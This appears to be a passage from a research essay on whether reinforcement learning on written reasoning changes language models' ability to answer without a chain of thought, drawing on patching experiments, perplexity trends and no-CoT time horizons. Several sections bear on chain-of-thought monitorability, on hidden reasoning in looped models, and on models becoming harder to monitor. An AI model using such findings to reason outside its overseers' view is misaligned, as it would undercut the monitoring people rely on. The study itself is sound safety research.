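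Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, developed a finer version, which moves the weights of single neurons or attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens). They applied it to instruction-following and scored each part by how much of the difference between the two models it restored. For direct answers, with D as the log-probability of the right answer, the score would be

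*share restored = (D with one layer changed − D at start) ÷ (D after RL − D at start)*

Suppose RL raised the chance of answering 113 from 12% to 27%, and the change in layer 14 alone raises it to 18%. Layer 14 then restores half the gain in log probability, because going from 12% to 18% and from 18% to 27% both multiply the chance by 1.5. When testing every part would take too long, Sun and colleagues multiply each weight's change by its gradient and add up the results within each part, which splits the inner product from the first-order formula by part.

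The hypotheses could be separated by measuring how training's changes to each layer affect both the direct answer and a written step, such as the probability of "161" after "23 × 7 =". If sharpening is right, the same layers should improve both. If amortisation is right, some layers should improve direct answers to two-step problems without improving either step alone. If atrophy is right, some layers should make direct answers worse, and undoing the changes to those layers should restore the answers. If undoing them leaves accuracy with written reasoning intact, the loss was forgetting. If that accuracy falls, the loss was interference.

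The test is also useful when direct scores haven't moved. If no layer has much effect, the no-effect hypothesis looks right. If several layers raise the score and others lower it, two real effects are cancelling out. The share restored is meaningless when direct scores haven't moved, because its formula divides by a number close to zero, so the researcher should report the raw changes instead.

Layers work on each other's output, so their separate effects may not add up to the total effect, though they might come close after RL. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base with linear approximations built around the base model. The approximation was very good for a model trained with GRPO, with a KL divergence of 0.042, and very poor for one trained on supervised examples, at 17.9. The layer test is therefore probably less reliable for the supervised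 run. Even after RL, a layer tested alone can seem to have no effect because it depends on a change in another layer.

A change in a layer can also be necessary without being sufficient. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified a small set of internal features for arithmetic. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from RL. Researchers can test necessity by repeating the training with some layers frozen. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) did this with models that answer questions about images, and freezing the late layers eliminated the gains. If freezing a suspect layer prevents the fall on four-step questions, that result is much stronger evidence than the effect of a patch applied afterwards.

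### Copying activations between checkpoints

The other test doesn't change the weights. The researcher gives both checkpoints the same direct prompt and copies the activations from one place in the later model into the same place in the earlier one. The earlier model then finishes the forward pass with its remaining layers. If its answer improves, the copied activations contained something useful that the earlier model hadn't computed.

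*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method to study how models keep track of which object is where. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B did this better than the original. Just one group of attention heads, those that fetch the final answer, accounted for the gap: copying their output from the fine-tuned models into the original raised it to the same level. The fine-tuned models used the same mechanism as the original, with some additional components, which is very close to what sharpening would look like.

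In the running example, if sharpening explains the gain, it should appear when the researcher copies activations from the layers where 161 forms, because the earlier model can already do the rest once it has a better representation of the product. If amortisation explains the gain, copying those activations should help much less, because the earlier model can't pass the product on to a subtraction. Most of the gain should appear only when the researcher copies activations from the later layers that connect the multiplication to the subtraction.

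The test for atrophy copies in the other direction, from the earlier model into the later one. If copying at an early layer restores 113, the layers after it still work and the damage lies before them. In an access failure, the later checkpoint's middle layers should work as well as before, and only the last few layers, which choose between "113" and a word like "First", should differ. Under the no-effect hypothesis, copying in either direction should change little.

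Copying everything at the last token of the prompt from the final layer would reproduce the other model's prediction exactly, so that result is uninformative. The informative result is the earliest layer, or the smallest group of heads, where copying changes the answer. Even then, the test locates where the skill takes effect, which may not be where training changed it. Sun and colleagues note that a part can seem crucial because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. This is a good reason to run both tests.

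The result can also depend on the measure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched activations within GPT-2 small and found that one attention head appeared harmful when measured by probability but not by the difference between two logits. Researchers should choose the measure before they look at the results.

Dalton copied activations between Olmo checkpoints during written addition, trying to make the model behave as if a carried 1 had been a 0 or the reverse. Probes could partly detect the carry in both checkpoints, but the patch never produced the predicted answer on 64 test pairs. A failed patch is hard to interpret because the carry may be spread over more tokens and layers than the patch covered, or the network may not use carries as people do.

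### Published runs that come close

Dalton's study is the closest published match to the first run. It compared Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after further training, first on pairs of better and worse replies and then with RL. On 290 two- to six-digit addition problems, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 93.1% when the models reasoned in writing. When the prompt asked for only the answer, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 86.9%, a difference of one question.

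This favours the no-effect hypothesis, but only for fairly easy sums. The comparison covers only the 290 questions on which both checkpoints finished their replies in both modes. That excludes more than half of the six-digit sums, because the later checkpoint often failed to stop on them. Each checkpoint was also tested on the other's written reasoning. The earlier checkpoint scored 89% after reading its own reasoning and 96% after reading the later checkpoint's, which suggests that training mainly improved what the model wrote.

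Direct answers showed one sign of change. On another 100 sums, both checkpoints were almost always right without reasoning (99% and 98%), but the average log-probability of the right answer fell from −0.154 to −0.392, equivalent to a drop in its geometric mean probability from 86% to 68%. The later checkpoint may have moved some probability to words that begin an explanation, which would be a mild access failure. There was another training stage before RL, so RL may not have caused the drop.

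Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, tracked a model's predictions without reasoning across training checkpoints, though in an unusual kind of RL. The model read part of a worked mathematics solution, wrote some reasoning, and earned a reward for correctly predicting how the text continued. They tested it at 2,048 places where the next token was hard to predict. During training, accuracy with reasoning rose from 29% to 55%, while accuracy without it stayed at around 48%.

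The flat line is evidence against both sharpening and amortisation in this setting. The evidence against sharpening is fairly good, because the model's reasoning shrank to short, repetitive templates that did little more than complete the nearby text. Predicting a token after such a template should be much the same task as predicting it directly. However, reasoning started out 19 points worse than direct prediction, so most of its rise may have come from the model learning to keep its own writing from disrupting its predictions. Only the last 7 points of the rise went beyond what the model could already do in one pass.

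*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares RL on written reasoning with RL on direct answers, in models that answer questions about images. On 500 questions about pictures of simple shapes, the base model scored 97.4% with a direct prompt. RL on direct answers raised this score to 98.4%, and RL in which the model first wrote out smaller questions raised it to 98.6%. Training with written steps therefore did not lower the direct score, but the questions were too easy to show much of a gain. The scoring also accepted any reply that contained the right answer, so some replies may have included written steps.

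Work by He and colleagues covers other parts of the design, with two checkpoints on MATH and a random-reward run. Kim and colleagues trained on the same successful chains but did not test direct answers. I found no published run that forces immediate answers at regular checkpoints throughout ordinary reasoning RL, with questions sorted by the number of steps they require. I also found no length-penalty or rehearsal runs in this form. Those two runs would do the most to distinguish amortisation from sharpening and forgetting from interference.

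## What the record of released models shows

No one has published forced-answer scores over the course of an ordinary reasoning RL run, so much of the remaining evidence comes from finished models. Several groups have tested how well these models answer without written reasoning, and the scores are rising. But a new model usually differs from the previous one in its pretraining, architecture and RL, so we can infer little about RL from the trend unless we know how much the other two contributed.

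### Perplexity as a measure of pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of pretraining for its own models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token in the text, take the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it, then average the negative natural logarithms:

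*log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) Σ log p(token | text so far)*

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.12, the log-perplexity is 0.97, and the perplexity is e to that power, or about 2.6. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

If the third token is the 113 in "23 × 7 − 48 = 113", the model had to predict it in a single forward pass, because the line contains no working. Raising its probability from 0.12 to 0.27 would lower the average negative log-probability to 0.70. Perplexity therefore partly measures single-pass skill, although few tokens in ordinary text depend on a calculation. Models with lower perplexity should be better at answering directly.

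Developers measure perplexity on the base model, the network as it is after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the result doesn't depend on the RL that follows. If two models have the same base perplexity and one has had far more RL, a difference in their answers without written reasoning might be due to the RL.

### What OpenAI's study found about RL

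In its monitorability study of 10 November 2026, OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its ability to control what its chain of thought contains (controllability). According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), OpenAI reported the ability to reason without a chain of thought as a time horizon and related it to the perplexity of each base model. This time horizon is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning.

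OpenAI concluded that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while RL and model-generated data can increase controllability. The study is good evidence that pretraining and architecture matter, but OpenAI doesn't claim in its summary that RL has no effect on direct answers. Showing that would require giving one base model increasing amounts of RL and finding that its direct answers got no better or worse. OpenAI may have left RL off the list of things that improve direct answers for other reasons, for example because its effects were small and inconsistent, or because the RL runs tested only controllability.

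Its result on controllability is also a reason not to generalise from one set of RL runs. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that controllability fell quickly as models received more post-training, the stage that includes RL. The effect of RL on direct answers might vary between training recipes too.

### Almost three years of flat pretraining

OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved while it was introducing reasoning RL, so the perplexity record provides a natural experiment. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

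Most of the decline came early, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of about 0.08. A decline of 0.022 a year would total slightly less, about 0.07, between late 2022 and February 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also finds little difference between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

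OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, in the middle of this flat period. If nothing else changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, single-pass scores should have risen if reasoning RL improves direct answers, fallen if it causes the ability to answer directly to atrophy, and stayed level if it has no effect.

GPT-4o and o3 would give the clearest comparison. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that the two models had about the same pretraining loss, but overall capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to RL. These general scores mainly show that o3 benefited from writing out its reasoning. Testing its direct answers would require turning that reasoning off, but OpenAI gave customers no setting to do so.

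### Direct answers improved over the same period

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated time horizons for mathematics problems that models answered immediately. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Greenblatt used Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME competition instead of timing people, so the doubling time is probably more reliable than the number of minutes.

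Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extended this work to 43 benchmarks in several subjects. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, and the horizon doubled every 373 days across models (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). The researchers also measured task length by the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, would use. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days (341 to 571). The trend was roughly the same when they dropped any single model or used only questions with measured human times.

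GPT-5.2 came out about 1,000 days after GPT-4. With a doubling time of 373 days, the horizon would grow about sixfold over that period, and even at the slow end of the interval it would almost triple. If OpenAI's models kept to this trend, their direct answers improved a great deal while their base perplexity barely moved. That would count against atrophy as the main effect. It would also mean that something other than lower perplexity caused the improvement, and RL is an obvious candidate.

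However, the trend describes frontier models generally, and other companies' pretraining may have improved while OpenAI's did not. A company can also improve direct answers after pretraining without reasoning RL, by fine-tuning the model on short replies. To use the flat period properly, someone would have to test GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the same questions and require immediate answers.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute tested the models before their release but after most or all of their training, so the tests can't show which stage of training caused the increase.

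### How a strong correlation can hide an effect of RL

OpenAI found that direct answers improve as perplexity falls. This correlation can be very strong even if RL also has a large effect on direct answers. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Time horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A, no RL | 0.90 | 1 minute |
| B, some RL | 0.90 | 1.4 minutes |
| C, much more RL | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
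| D | 0.84 | 4 minutes |
| E | 0.80 | 8 minutes |
| F | 0.76 | 16 minutes |

The correlation between log-perplexity and log-horizon is −0.98. Yet the horizon doubled between models A and C with no change in perplexity, and in this example RL caused the whole increase. The correlation is still strong because the three later models vary so much that the spread among the first three hardly affects it. The perplexities of OpenAI's real models follow a similar pattern, staying flat for a long period and then falling rapidly.

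The rapid fall is some evidence about timing. In Redwood Research's projection, the horizon reaches about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary of draganover's analysis, estimates 25 minutes for an internal OpenAI model, with error bars from 15 to 50. If that is right, progress sped up a great deal in the same year that pretraining did, which suggests that pretraining was a major cause. However, the two figures may not be based on comparable tasks. And if the 25 minutes was projected from the model's perplexity rather than measured, it isn't separate evidence that perplexity drives the skill.

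### What else changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

Pretraining may have improved more than the published figures suggest. GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the figures may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, a log-perplexity of 0.91 per token gives a total of 865 rather than 910. The model would then be 5% better at predicting the code, even though the published number hadn't changed. In that case, some of the improvement in direct answers could come from pretraining.

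The set of held-out code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement. Ord also criticised the use of code, because recent models train on more of it, which could make their pretraining look better than it is in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the perplexity of open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice of text hardly affected the main result, which is some evidence against Ord's second criticism.

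Even if the perplexity figures are accurate, two base models with the same perplexity can differ in ways that affect their direct answers. One may have fewer layers but better training data, so it predicts ordinary text equally well but can take fewer steps on a problem in one pass. A newer model may also have been trained on more mathematics, including some of the test questions. Developers often train small models on a larger model's answers, which can improve the small models' direct answers without any RL of their own. Developers also usually train a model on short replies after its reasoning RL, which could restore skills that the RL had damaged.

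RL can also contribute to later models through their pretraining data. Suppose a reasoning model solves thousands of problems in writing, and its developer includes the final answers, without the working, in the pretraining text for the next model. In this form of distillation, the next model trains directly on *P(113 | question)*, without the steps the earlier model wrote out. Its perplexity on similar text should fall and its direct answers should improve. In the perplexity record, this would look like progress in pretraining, even though the solutions came from an earlier model's RL.

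### Comparing open models at the same perplexity

Open-weight models make it easier to separate pretraining from later training, because outsiders can measure the base model and the finished model on the same text. Ivanov did this for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Their capability was measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Ivanov fitted a line of the form

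*score = a − b × log-perplexity + c × release date*

so that *c* gives the yearly improvement at a fixed perplexity. It was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, or about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving overall. The line explained 90% of the variation in scores.

Much of the progress in open models has therefore come from something other than better perplexity. But the models were allowed to reason in writing for these scores, so the extra progress could consist entirely of better chains of thought. Repeating the calculation with scores for forced answers would be much more useful here. A value of *c* close to zero would suggest that post-training adds little to direct answers overall, and a clearly positive value would mean that it adds something. Neither result would separate the effect of reasoning RL from the effects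 of distillation and later fine-tuning, which also changed over those 18 months.

draganover's analysis, from 5 December 2026, does concern answers without written reasoning. It concludes that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. According to Barlark, its check on open models covered 25 of them and estimated perplexity on one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages. Private text is a sensible choice, because the models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

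This is further evidence that pretraining matters, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's correlation. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and have more layers, so the correlation could partly reflect depth. It also doesn't show whether two models with the same perplexity but different amounts of RL answer equally well. Open models probably include such pairs, since developers often release several finished models built on one base.

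The analysis also covers closed models, and the public interfaces of some offer no way to prevent reasoning. Barlark reports that it excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of samples and, for the remaining Claude models, counted every sample with reasoning as wrong. This guards well against leaked reasoning but can create a false trend. Suppose two models can each answer 40% of the questions directly. The first reasons anyway on 9% of samples, spread evenly over the questions, so it scores about 36%. The second always follows the instruction not to reason and scores 40%. RL that only taught a model to follow such instructions would therefore look like it had improved single-pass skill. This could happen, since OpenAI found that RL can increase controllability. Reporting the share of rejected samples for each model would help detect it.

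### Why Astra is weak evidence about RL

The largest recent jump in answering without written reasoning is also the hardest to attribute to a cause. Barlark reports that draganover fitted a line relating perplexity to unwritten reasoning, using only the models before GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above that line on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 8 above it on another. OpenAI included Astra in the models it used to fit its line, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes Astra look ordinary.

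Only a few earlier models determine the line and the scatter around it, so the figures of 6.6 and 8 are rough. A gap that large is still unlikely to be due to chance, but a model's distance from the line reflects everything that perplexity doesn't capture, including its RL, later fine-tuning and architecture.

Astra may have an unusual architecture that helps it answer without written reasoning. According to the Slashdot story, it repeats some of its layers for each token, but *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) calls such claims architecture rumours. If they are right, Astra could compute 161 on one pass through the layers and subtract 48 on the next, even if RL had not improved either calculation.

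Pachocki has played down the change. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, quotes a statement that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits how much looping there can be, but doubling the depth could still matter. In He and colleagues' rotation experiments, small networks with 8 layers could follow more than three times as many rotations as those with 4, though a large language model may not use extra layers as well.

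Greater general capability could also explain why Astra writes less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* describes this as the main alternative to looping, because a more capable model makes fewer intermediate mistakes and so needs fewer tokens to correct them. According to the same Chinese article, Raschka favours this explanation and points to two models in the GPT-5.6 family. Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concludes from this that Sol's reasoning is hidden. However, a model that makes fewer mistakes may still need to write out the remaining steps, so this argument doesn't explain Astra's high scores when it writes no reasoning.

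OpenAI could separate the effect of RL from that of looping by comparing Astra's checkpoints from before and after its reasoning RL, making both answer immediately with the same number of loops. The checkpoints would have the same architecture and pretraining, so neither could explain a difference between them. Running the finished model with fewer loops would show how much of its ability to answer immediately depends on the depth that looping adds, although a model trained with a fixed number of loops might do badly with fewer because it had never run that way.
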